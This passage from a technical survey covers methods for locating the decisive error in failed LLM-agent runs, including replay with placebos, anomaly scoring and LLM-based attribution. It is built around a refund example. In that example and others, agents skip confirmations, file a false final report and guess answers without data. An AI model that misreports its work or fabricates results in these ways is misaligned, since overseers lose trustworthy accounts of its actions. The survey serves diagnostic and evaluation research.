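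Most of the benefit is in τ-bench, which has short runs and an explicit policy. Rules from the tools and policy alone raised step accuracy from 32.2% to 41.4%, rules from the run alone raised it to 43.7%, and both together raised it to 48.3%. The 54.0% comes from a version that chose the step first and then the type of failure. In the long Magentic-One runs, rules that the model generated all at once lowered accuracy from 31.8% to 25.0% when the judge received the violations with no other help. The best version there used only a checklist of failure types. Generating rules step by step worked better on the Magentic-One runs of up to 50 steps, where the violations and the checklist together raised accuracy from 42.0% to 46.9%. Barke and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms can mislead the judge.

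These results also somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the best version differs from one group to the next and a new user would not know in advance which to choose. In a revised edition of the study, with 170 runs, the best versions gained about 2 to 13 percentage points over the judge alone. Its summary reports an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, which again can only be a relative figure.

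### Learning from many runs

With enough runs, a program can estimate which steps are unusual without anyone writing rules or choosing a single golden run.

FAMAS, a method for multi-agent systems from 2025, repeats the failed task many times and looks at which actions accompany failure. It adapts a technique from software testing in which programmers suspect the lines of code that run mostly in failing tests. One standard formula for this is:

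`suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))`

`F` is the number of failed runs, `f` is the number of failed runs that contain the action, and `p` is the number of successful runs that contain it. Suppose the shop repeats the refund task ten times in a test environment. Four runs fail, and only those four have 5102 in the note. The wrong note scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. Listing the orders happens in all ten runs and scores 4/√(4 × 10), or about 0.63. FAMAS uses its own formula, which also accounts for how often each agent and action appears within a run.

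The wrong policy check and the wrong payment would also score 1, because they follow from the wrong note every time. The formula can separate the error from normal activity but not from the error's consequences, so the investigator still has to look at the order of events. The ten repetitions also cost money, and the shop learns nothing from them if the failure never happens again.

**Learning from successful runs.** *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAT, a method that needs only successful runs for training. OAT turns each step into a list of numbers taken from a language model's internal activity as it processes that step. A small neural network then learns how these numbers normally change over a successful run. For a failed run, OAT computes the expected numbers for each step and measures their squared distance from the actual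 ones. The steps with the largest distances are the suspected errors.

The researchers trained OAT on fewer than 100 successful runs from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools, and tested it on 88 failed runs. They had marked every uncorrected error that contributed to each failure, so a run could have several correct answers. OAT achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the marked steps, of 0.435. GPT-5, used to read each run and identify the wrong steps, scored 0.181.

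That lead is large partly because GPT-5 was a weak baseline on this test, where choosing one step at random scored 0.255. Two much older anomaly-detection methods, which look at each step separately, both scored 0.411. Most of OAT's advantage over GPT-5 therefore seems to come from comparing steps with successful runs rather than from modelling how a run develops. When Yeh and colleagues applied the trained system to Who&When, which has different tasks and agents, it scored 0.225 against 0.152 for GPT-5.

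OAT also takes only about a second per run on two powerful graphics processors, while GPT-5 took nearly 40 seconds. Most of OAT's time is spent extracting the numbers from the language model. A company could use OAT to decide which steps a person should read first.

**Learning from failed runs.** Companies also accumulate failed runs, and usually nobody has marked where they went wrong. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, published in October, describe a method called SOAP that learns from these. It relies on the fact that even in a failed run, most steps are ordinary:

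1. SOAP turns every step in the collection of failed runs into a list of numbers, much as OAT does.
2. It uses a standard technique, singular value decomposition, to find the main patterns along which these numbers vary. It keeps a selected range of patterns, because the strongest may reflect only style and format and the weakest may be noise.
3. Each step of a new failed run receives a suspicion score, which is high if the step fits the selected patterns poorly.
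4. SOAP passes some of the suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. It estimates this dependence from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each piece of text draws on earlier text.

The last stage is needed because a consequence can look stranger than its cause. In the refund run, a payment of 400 euros for a chair is more conspicuous than a note with two swapped digits. If `S(i)` is the first score of step `i` and `B(i)` is the weighted average score of the later steps that draw on it, the final score is:

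`S(i) + γ × B(i)`

γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much suspicion is passed back to earlier steps. Adding this stage raised step accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on one part of Who&When, but only from 61.4% to 61.8% on CORRECT-Error, a larger collection.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared SOAP with OAT, with StepFinder, which learns from runs with artificial errors at known steps, and with ErrorProbe, which prompts a language model to analyse the run and verify its findings. All four used the same small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows how often each method named exactly the labelled step:

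| Collection of failed runs | SOAP | OAT | StepFinder | ErrorProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, Captain-Agent (126 runs) | 47.6% | 16.7% | 15.9% | 39.7% |
| Who&When, Magentic-One (58) | 34.5% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 21.8% |
| CORRECT-Error (2,226) | 61.8% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent (85) | 35.7% | 15.4% | 18.3% | 23.3% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One (91) | 23.2% | 18.8% | 6.7% | 20.3% |

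SOAP leads in every row, but some of the test sets are small. The researchers used half of each collection for testing, so the 34.5% in the second row is ten runs out of 29. ErrorProbe also did better on the last collection when it used GPT-4o, with 28.3%. Although SOAP learns its patterns without step labels, the researchers used labels on another 20% of the runs to choose its settings, including γ and the range of patterns. A company with no labelled runs would have to get its settings from elsewhere.

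OAT's low scores here are consistent with its own paper, where it could flag three steps per run rather than the one allowed here. In that test, one of the flagged steps was the labelled step in 45% of the Who&When runs.

Neither OAT nor SOAP explains why a step is suspicious. An unusual step may be a sensible response to an unusual request, and a small error, such as two swapped digits, may barely change the numbers that represent a step. A high score is therefore a reason to read the step, but the investigator still needs the order list to show that 5102 was wrong.

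### When a golden run goes stale

A golden run is correct only under the conditions in which it was recorded. If the lamp now costs 45 euros, an exact comparison will reject a correct refund. If the shop renames a tool or updates the harness, every run may differ from the golden one at the same step. Developers usually notice these problems quickly because good runs begin to fail. A policy change is more dangerous. If the shop starts to require a photograph of the damage, a comparison with the old golden run will still pass refunds made without one.

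Collections of successful runs have the same weakness. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues point out that the reference set for a method like OAT needs checking and can become outdated as agents and their tasks change. Their own collection of failed runs can also become outdated, since a new model may fail in new ways.

The shop can store each golden run with the model, harness and tool versions that produced it, the policy in force at the time, and a copy of the relevant data. When any of these changes, the shop should repeat the task and have someone check the new run before it replaces the old one. If the shop replaced golden runs automatically whenever a new run differed, any error in the new run would become part of the standard.

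The check on a golden run has to cover the agent's steps as well as its result. In its tutorial, Google tells developers to inspect the trace before they save a session as a test case. It warns about an agent that guesses the right refund amount without querying the database, which it calls a "lucky hallucination". If developers saved such a run, later agents that queried the database would appear to make an unnecessary call.

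## Re-running from a suspected step

Tracing the order number backwards and comparing the run with a golden run both lead to the note at step 3 of the refund run. Neither method shows that a correct note would have prevented the loss, since the agent could have written 5120 in the note and still sent 5102 to the payment tool. To find out, the shop can restore the run to just before step 3, correct the note and let the agent continue. *DoVer* (2025) used this approach of testing a diagnosis as a hypothesis in multi-agent systems.

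Reading alone often gives the wrong answer. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) report that a language model reading traces with planted faults named the faulty step or one next to it only 57.3% of the time. They also prove that when two causes could have produced the same log, rereading it cannot reduce the rate of wrong repairs below a certain minimum. A re-run can reduce the rate further because it adds new evidence.

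### The procedure

An investigator who suspects step `t` can test it like this:

1. Restore everything to its state just before step `t`. For the refund, this means the order database, the payment ledger, the saved notes and the text in the model's context.
2. Check that the earlier steps reproduce exactly, by running the recorded calls again and comparing each result with the log. If a result differs, stop and find out why.
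3. Execute the corrected action in place of the original one, and give the model its result.
4. Let the same model continue with the same settings until it stops. Repeat this several times from the same restored state.
5. Run a placebo. Restore the state again, replay the agent's original action, and let the model continue afresh the same number of times.
6. Subtract the placebo's success rate from the success rate after the correction.

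Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this difference to score diagnoses and call it causal repair. With `k` continuations of each kind:

`effect = (successes after correction / k) − (successes after placebo / k)`

Suppose the shop counts a refund run as a success if the ledger ends with a single new entry, for 40 euros against order 5120. It tests two corrections, with 20 continuations of each kind:

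| Step and correction | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: the note contains 5120 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Step 5: the agent asks the customer to confirm the item | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.95 − 0 = 0.95 |

In the two successful placebo runs at step 3, the agent noticed the words "office chair" and went back to the order list. No placebo run could succeed at step 5, because replaying the original action sends the 400 euros.

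Both corrections repair the run, so a successful repair does not identify the earliest cause. Neither does the size of the effect. Step 5 scores higher although the error began at step 3, because a late correction leaves the agent fewer chances to make another mistake. The earliest-correction rule selects step 3, the first step where a correction clearly beats the placebo. Canale and Soulis say that their score measures effective interventions rather than root causes. In their example, an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40, and a correction at either step counts as a valid answer.

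### Why the placebo is necessary

An agent that gets a second try may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis replayed agents' own actions at randomly chosen steps of failed runs, and 27.7% of the continuations succeeded without any correction. A successful run may also have been lucky. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated 54 successful runs of multi-agent systems three times each with the same settings. For 39 of the 54 runs, at least one repetition failed.

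A sensible correction can work no better than a retry. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) rolled 55 wrong runs back to a checkpoint and tried several repairs. Letting the model continue again with no other change recovered 16% of them. Sending the faulty step to a calculator should have fixed the most common arithmetic error, but it did not clearly beat the plain retry.

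The placebo does not help if the test for success is too loose. Luan and colleagues describe a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The agents never obtained the weather data. A complete re-run still produced the accepted answer of 30%, with a note that it was based on general historical patterns. An investigator should therefore read some of the successful continuations to see whether the agent fixed the problem or guessed.

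The number of continuations also matters. If 18 of 20 continuations succeed in one condition and 2 of 20 in the other, the effect is 0.80, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.52 to 0.90. With 4 of 5 against 1 of 5, the effect is 0.60, but the interval extends down to about zero. Five continuations can be enough for a benchmark that averages over many failures, but they provide little evidence about a single incident.

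### ReplayRCA: diagnoses put to the test

Canale and Soulis published ReplayRCA in October 2026. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and email customers. The simulation is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. A program checks the final state, including every refund to the cent.

To exclude failures that were just bad luck, they kept only runs where the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts and then succeeded in no more than 20% of replays from its first irreversible action. (The 27.7% for random steps is higher, presumably because many of those steps came earlier, so the agent could redo more of its decisions.) This left 62 failed runs with an average of 66 steps. Thirteen models were each given the complete runs and told that they had failed, but not why. For each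 run, the model named one step and one replacement action.

The models' average effects ranged from 32.3 to 51.3 percentage points. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, but none of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. The Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points at the higher setting.

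One run shows how a reasonable-looking diagnosis can fail. An agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It paid a series of refunds and then sent an email that lacked required content, which was the only fault the checking program found. The models proposed these corrections:

| Correction | Models | Successes after correction | Successes after placebo | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
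| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Rewrite the email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Change the refund at step 42 from 2.66 to 12.26 euros | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The refund of 2.66 euros was already correct, so the last correction introduced an error into a run that would often have recovered without help. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which proposed the correction, was among the top four models overall. A reader who saw only its explanation would have had to recalculate the compensation to notice the error.

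Agreement between models is some evidence for a diagnosis, but not a substitute for replay. Corrections at the step most other models chose had an average effect of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points at other steps. But choosing the right step is not enough if the replacement action is wrong, and GPT-6 Astra, which agreed with the majority most often, came only eighth in repairing the runs.

The position of a correction also affects its score. When models themselves chose to correct the final step, 90% of the continuations succeeded, partly because these failed runs were often missing just one action at the end. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to correct the final step in every run, the average effect of its corrections fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

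In a second experiment, models acted as live supervisors who could replace one action just before it became irreversible, without knowing how the run would end. On the same 62 failures, GPT-6.1 Sol did 14.5 points worse as a supervisor than when it diagnosed the runs afterwards. Three other models showed no clear difference. So an investigator who finds a correction that works can't assume the same model would have caught the mistake in time.

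These results come from one simulated business, and one small model produced 41 of the 62 failures. Failures of stronger agents may be harder to repair. Canale and Soulis tried to collect some, but the stronger agent they used failed too inconsistently to provide suitable runs.

### Causal Agent Replay: redrawing a decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, June 2026) describes a system that gives the model the same context again and lets it choose afresh, rather than supplying a correction. If the bad outcome then becomes much rarer, it depended on the original choice. The system can also force a particular action, change a tool result, edit the context or switch to another model.

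Redrawing a step can make it look responsible for an error that happened later. Suppose the refund agent swaps the digits in one run out of ten. If the shop redraws step 1, the agent also repeats steps 2 and 3 and will usually write the correct note this time, so step 1 appears to have a large effect even though nothing was wrong with it.

Shah handles this with a point-of-commitment rule, which picks the latest step where redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero. After that step, the outcome is more or less settled. In the refund run, the rule would pick step 3 if redrawing steps 4 and 5 rarely saved the money. But if redrawing step 5 sometimes led the agent to ask for confirmation, enough repetitions would make that small effect detectable, and the rule would pick step 5 instead.

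Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, compared this rule with an alternative on a simple simulated process with four steps. The second step retrieves some information, the fourth usually acts on it, and the other two don't affect the outcome. Redrawing the irrelevant first step had exactly the same measured effect as redrawing the retrieval. The alternative reuses the original random numbers for all later steps, so a later choice changes only if its input has changed. In 52 of 60 simulated runs, the alternative selected the retrieval while Shah's rule selected the final action. Mahale considers both answers defensible, because the retrieval is the choice that made the difference and the final action is the point where the outcome became inevitable.

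A step can be at fault even when its measured effect is zero. If a model always confuses 5102 and 5120 when it reads this order list, redrawing step 3 will produce the same wrong note every time, so the measured effect will be zero. Forcing the correct note would reveal the problem. Mahale therefore recommends checking how often redrawing changed the action. Even with shared random numbers, the retrieval in the simulated process had a measured effect of zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect influences cancelled out.

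### Dividing credit between two mistakes

Some failures need two mistakes, as the refund needed both the wrong note and the skipped confirmation. If an investigator corrects each mistake while leaving the other in place, each looks almost fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to more than their combined effect.

Shah divides the credit with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds over every order in which they could join. His test uses an artificial process that ends badly only if two particular steps both go wrong. The total effect in this test is 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the system redraws it:

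| Steps held at their original mistakes | Probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Holding the first mistake in place adds 0.21 to the probability, and holding the second in place as well adds another 0.70. Each step comes first in half of the possible orders, so its share is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2, or 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant one. If each step were tested alone with the other mistake left in place, both would get 0.70, for an impossible total of 1.40.

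The test shows that the calculation works when the right answer is known in advance. Shah did not validate the system on failed runs of real agents, and its demonstrations use mock tools. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for longer runs the program must estimate the shares from a random sample of orders.

### CausalFlow's lenient score

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, May 2026) uses a language model to propose three replacements for each step of a failed run. Each step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any of its replacements turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. By this measure, the system repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

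The score is lenient because it counts the best of three attempts and has no placebo. In the refund example, 10% of the placebo runs at step 3 succeeded. If a useless replacement had the same 10% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Across six such steps, the chance of wrongly identifying at least one as the cause of the failure would be about 85%. This calculation assumes the model makes its later decisions afresh each time.

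Most of these repairs were never carried out, which is a larger weakness. The system re-ran the corrected steps only for MBPP, a set of programming tasks that accounts for 201 of the 555 repairs. For the other three benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, web research and medical browsing, it predicted whether the replacement would have worked. The MBPP results also contain an error, since they list 523 successes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, out of only 947 tasks. A score of 1 is a good reason to test a step properly, with repeated continuations and a placebo, but it does not establish that the step caused the failure.

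### A proposed reporting standard

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to the common practice of reading finished runs and assigning causes to them. A reader of a transcript can't distinguish something that caused a failure from something that merely accompanied it. In November, they proposed that anyone who attributes a failure to something in the agent's history should provide two things:

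- **Evidence from an intervention.** The same agent continues from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the respect named by the explanation. A method that doesn't do this for every case needs validation on a representative set of cases where someone has.
- **A replay certificate.** This is a measured rate of agreement between the restored run and the original, without any correction. Depending on the claim, the two may have to match step by step, or only produce similar results over many repetitions.

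They found that several earlier systems, including DoVer, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow, re-run agents, but that none reports such a certificate. ReplayRCA comes closer because, before every correction, it repeats all the earlier actions and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte.

Their experiment shows why the certificate is useful. They saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same saved state behaved identically, so the restoration seemed to work. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers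 restored that position, every copy matched the original.

The final grade was the same in every case, so the experiment does not show that such differences change an investigator's conclusion. The standard is also only a proposal, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied it to a failure. Still, comparing a replay with the original run is an easy precaution, and comparing two replays with each other would have missed this fault.

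They also warn against correcting only what the agent reads when the mistake has already changed the outside world. If the shop changes the note in the model's context to 5120 after step 5, the agent will proceed as if it were refunding the lamp, but the ledger will already contain a refund for the chair. The original run could not have reached that state.

### How exact does the match have to be?

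Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tried to reproduce 71 archived failures from AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. They re-ran the agents' code and compared the printed output, the database changes and the test verdict. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched on all three. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched.

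Most of the mismatches were minor. In 25 runs, the first difference was in text about when a login token would expire. When the comparison covered only the databases and verdicts, the gap between the two methods shrank from 26 runs to four. But a live agent would read the changed text and might react to it, so ignoring such differences is safer when the later actions are fixed in advance.

Reconstructions can match on all of these checks and still differ. In one case, two reconstructions of the same run had the same output, databases and verdict. But when Liu and Lu ran the same short program in both, one accepted a request to read and write data and the other rejected it, because their login tokens differed in a way the checks hadn't covered. The shop should therefore check whatever the agent may use after the suspected step, including login sessions, and state in its report what it compared.

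### Why a run may not repeat itself

A re-run can differ from the original run simply because of random sampling, which repeated continuations deal with. A less obvious reason is that a model server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the group slightly changes the arithmetic for each request. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which requested 1,000 answers to the same prompt at temperature zero and received 80 different ones, all identical for the first 102 tokens. With software designed to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were the same. A change of graphics processor or software version can still alter the result.

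A company that uses a model through a provider's API may be unable to control any of this, and the provider may update or withdraw the model. Running the correction and the placebo in the same period helps, because any change then affects both. If the placebo succeeds most of the time, the model or its environment may have changed since the failure, and the replay can no longer test the diagnosis.

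Outside systems change too. Luan and colleagues describe a run in which Wikipedia had responded normally. During the replay, Wikipedia's server returned an error code for too many requests, and the agent failed in a different way.

Re-running from the beginning adds drift, because the agent may make different choices before it reaches the suspected step. Who&When Pro, a newer collection of failed runs, makes this objection to AgenTracer, which regenerates whole runs. Luan and colleagues avoid this drift by recording every response from the models and tools. During a replay, their system supplies the recorded responses up to the chosen step and stops if the agent makes a request that doesn't match the record.

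In a test on 536 failures, the same failure recurred in 80.78% of replays that reused recorded steps and 67.97% of complete re-runs. Most replays could reuse only two or three steps, and their advantage over complete re-runs was about 10 percentage points. The advantage rose to about 26 points when replays reused nine or more steps. A language model judged whether two failures were the same, and people who checked 72 of its verdicts agreed with 64.

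Precise control also made it easier to tell what caused a repair. Re-running the whole task up to three times repaired 6.90% of the failures, while correcting the agent once at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%. Replaying once from a random step, without any evidence about the failure, repaired 3.73%. The most successful method both chose the step and told the agent what to fix, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

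### Side effects, cost and hidden answers

A replay needs to run in a sandbox, a closed copy of the shop's systems in which payments and emails have no outside effect. If the shop ran the 20 placebo continuations from step 3 with its real payment tool, it would send the customer another 7,200 euros through the 18 that failed.

Recorded responses are not enough for this. After the correction at step 3, the agent should call `check_policy(5120)`, which it never did in the original run, so the log has no response for that call. The sandbox needs a working copy of the policy tool and a way to answer questions on the customer's behalf. The closer these are to the real tool and customer, the more you can learn from the result about the original failure.

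Re-running takes a lot of compute, which limits how many steps an investigator can test. ReplayRCA needed 6,258 continuations and 822 million input tokens, including development. Testing every step of a 100-step run with 20 corrections and 20 placebos each would take 4,000 continuations, so it makes more sense to trace the error first and replay two or three suspected steps. In TraceElephant's experiments, re-running raised step accuracy by only three percentage points, which also suggests that replay works best as an addition to a good log. Wang, Ge and colleagues' system first shortens the run by removing steps and checking that the error still occurs. In their study, this reduced the median failed run from 129 steps to eight, though the shortening itself requires re-runs.

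A correction can also give the agent the answer. Suppose the investigator changes the note at step 3 to "Refund the lamp, order 5120, 40 euros, and ask the customer to confirm first". The agent will probably succeed, but the same instructions would probably have worked at step 1 too. Success would therefore show only that the agent can follow instructions, and wouldn't establish that step 3 was at fault. The correction should change only the suspected error, here two digits.

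Canale and Soulis limit this problem by allowing only one tool call. They delete free-text explanations from it and shorten other text so that a diagnosing model can't send the agent a plan. The limit is weaker at the end of a run, where the correct action may itself be the answer. One can also insert the same correction at a step nobody suspects. If runs succeed just as often, the information in the correction probably made the difference, regardless of where the agent received it.

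### When nobody can replay the run

Replay may be impossible because the shop kept no copy of its database, the provider has withdrawn the model, or an outside system has no test version. Some weaker tests are still available.

One option is to replay the tool calls without the model. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did this for customer-service runs from τ-bench. After each change an agent made to the database, a program checked whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. It found a step that made success impossible in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing, and nothing it had done ruled out success. For the refund, this test could select the payment at step 5, as TraceElephant's rule can, but it would not find the note.

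An investigator can also ask a language model what would have happened if a step had gone differently. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint and traces the steps that could have led to it. A model then proposes up to four hypothetical repairs and judges whether each would resolve the complaint and how much it would change. On the two parts of Who&When, this method's accuracy in locating the labelled step was 36.59% and 13.51% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method. Nobody carried out the repairs, so these results measure only agreement with human labels.

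A third approach is to test the agent on similar tasks. *ProbeAgent* (2026) builds new tasks in which the same mistake could occur and counts how many reproduce it. The shop could create customers with pairs of order numbers that differ only by two swapped digits. If the agent often confused them, the diagnosis would become more plausible and the shop would know about a wider weakness, but it would not prove that the agent made this mistake with the lamp.

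With a complete log, the investigator can state as fact that the model received the number 5120, wrote 5102 in the note and used 5102 in both later calls. The investigator can also reasonably infer that a correct note would have prevented the payment, but the incident report should describe this as untested and give no percentage. Some claims about prevention don't depend on the model. For example, the shop can send the recorded call `issue_refund(5102, 400)` to a test copy of the harness and see whether a rule requiring confirmation stops it.

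## How well language models find the decisive step

Labelling failed runs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. They usually test a model by giving it the log of a failed run, asking it for the decisive step, and counting the answer as correct only if it matches the human label. Experts often disagree about that label, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible.

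### Three ways to ask

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three methods when they published Who&When in 2025, and later studies still use them for comparison.

The simplest method is to give the model the whole log at once and ask it to identify the decisive step. The model has all the evidence, including how the run ended, but it has to pick one step out of a very long text. In the refund run, it could easily mistake step 5, where the money left the account, for the decisive one.

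A model can also read the log one step at a time, judge after each step whether it contains the decisive error, and stop at the first one it flags. Because the model hasn't read the later steps, it can't tell a harmless slip from a fatal one. The chance of a false alarm also grows with each step it reads. If the model wrongly flags 5% of correct steps and the error is at step 20, it will reach that step in only 0.95¹⁹, or 38%, of runs.

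In the last method, the model decides whether the error is in the first or second half of the log, then does the same with the half it chose, until one step remains. A log of 64 steps needs six decisions, and one wrong decision rules out the correct step for good. Even if each decision is 90% reliable, all six will be right only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. The refund run could mislead the model at the first decision, because the faulty note is in the first half but the words "office chair", the payment and the false report are all in the second.

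Who&When contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. In 2025, the best result for naming the responsible agent was 53.5%, and the best for naming the step was 14.2%. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, repeated all three methods on the same 184 runs with current models. These are the results for the Chinese model GLM-5.2:

| Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps |
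|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% |
| Step by step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% |
| Halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% |

Of the three methods, reading the whole log was the best for finding the agent at fault and the right part of the run, but the worst for finding the exact step. Deng and colleagues tried three models, and each missed by exactly one step in about 30% of its answers. Perhaps the models lose count in a long text, or they name the step just before or after the mistake because its cause or effect is easier to spot there.

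The last column makes the models look better at finding the decisive step than they are. In 126 of the 184 runs, the log has at most ten steps, so a guess near the middle will often be within three steps of the correct one.

### The strongest models with a plain prompt

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) tested several leading commercial models on part of Who&When. It reported results separately for short logs, which average nine steps, and long logs, which average 29.

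| Model | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, long logs | Correct agent, short logs | Correct agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% | 65.1% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% | 61.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% | 61.9% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 57.1% | 67.9% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short and 28 long logs, about half of the collection. If so, each long log counts for 3.6 percentage points, and Opus 4.8 beat Opus 5 on long logs by only one run. Opus 5 found the step in 10 of the 28, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 54%. This is too imprecise to rank the models in the table on long logs. The table's figures also don't belong in the same ranking as those of Deng and colleagues, who used all 184 runs.

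Language models have clearly improved at this task since 2025. But anyone who asks Opus 5 for the decisive step in a long log can expect a wrong answer about two times in three, even though it usually identifies the right agent.

### DeFA: tracing who used what

DeFA, the system that Deng and colleagues built, has a language model work out how the steps depend on each other before it looks for a culprit. On the refund run it would go roughly like this:

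1. **Recover the connections.** DeFA matches each tool request to its result and each delegated job to the step that carries it out. A language model then adds a link wherever a later step uses something from an earlier one. The order list feeds the note, and the note feeds the policy check and the payment.
2. **Collect suspicious steps.** The model compares every step with the requirements of the task. It might list the wrong number in the note, the policy check on a chair, the payment without confirmation and the false final report.
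3. **Trace causes and effects.** For each suspicious step, the model looks for the source of the problem and checks whether later steps used it, made it worse or corrected it. This can add steps that were missing from the list.
4. **Judge.** The model compares the candidates. It asks whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point, and whether the run would then have succeeded. DeFA doesn't re-run the agent, so the answer is a prediction.

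DeFA splits long logs into segments. The model reads one segment in detail together with summaries of the others, so it can still check whether a later part of the run used a wrong value.

Deng and colleagues illustrate the method with a run in which agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten instead. The answer at step 19 was five films, but the correct number was six. DeFA followed the chain from step 12 to 16 to 19 and, in agreement with the human label, identified step 16 as the decisive one, because the table was right and the agent misread it.

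The table compares DeFA's exact-step accuracy with the best of seven other methods, which include AgentRx. The results for Who&When Pro, the newer collection, cover 300 of its text runs.

| Model that did the reading | DeFA, Who&When | Next best, Who&When | DeFA, Who&When Pro | Next best, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.7% | 43.5% | 80.3% | 72.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.9% | 39.1% | 76.3% | 72.3% |
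| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0% | 42.4% | 77.7% | 71.7% |

The links between steps account for much of the gain. When Deng and colleagues kept the same list of candidates but hid the links from the final judge, accuracy with GLM-5.2 on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The full system included the labelled step among its final candidates in 83.2% of runs, but in nearly a third of all runs it included that step and then chose another.

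DeFA's advantage is mostly in finding the exact step. On Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it came within three steps of the labeled step in 69.0% of runs, compared with 72.8% for the same model given the whole log and a plain prompt. DeFA also makes nearly nine model calls per run. The plain prompt may be good enough for an investigator who only wants to know which part of the log to read.

Long logs remain difficult. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA with GLM-5.2 found the exact step only 17.2% of the time, which was still better than the other methods. Deng and colleagues did not test DeFA with Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra, so it isn't clear how much its extra structure would help a stronger model.

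Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's output to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, agents with these instructions scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than agents whose instructions came from Trace2Skill's own failure analysis.

### FALAT: forming an expectation first

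*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also traces dependencies, but first a model writes down how the task should have gone, without seeing the agents' steps. It works from the task, the agents' roles, the available tools and the wrong final answer. The system starts this way because later steps can make sense given an earlier mistake. Once the refund agent had written 5102 in its note, checking the policy for 5102 was a sensible next step, and a reader following the agent's account may not notice anything wrong. An expectation written beforehand might include "confirm that the order number belongs to the lamp".

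FALAT then summarises the log at several levels of detail, marks suspicious steps and labels the relation between each pair. A step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, be unrelated to it, or introduce a new error. It may also produce output that no later step uses. FALAT uses these labels to drop mistakes that never reached the final answer. It keeps up to three candidates and assesses whether correcting each one would have produced the right result.

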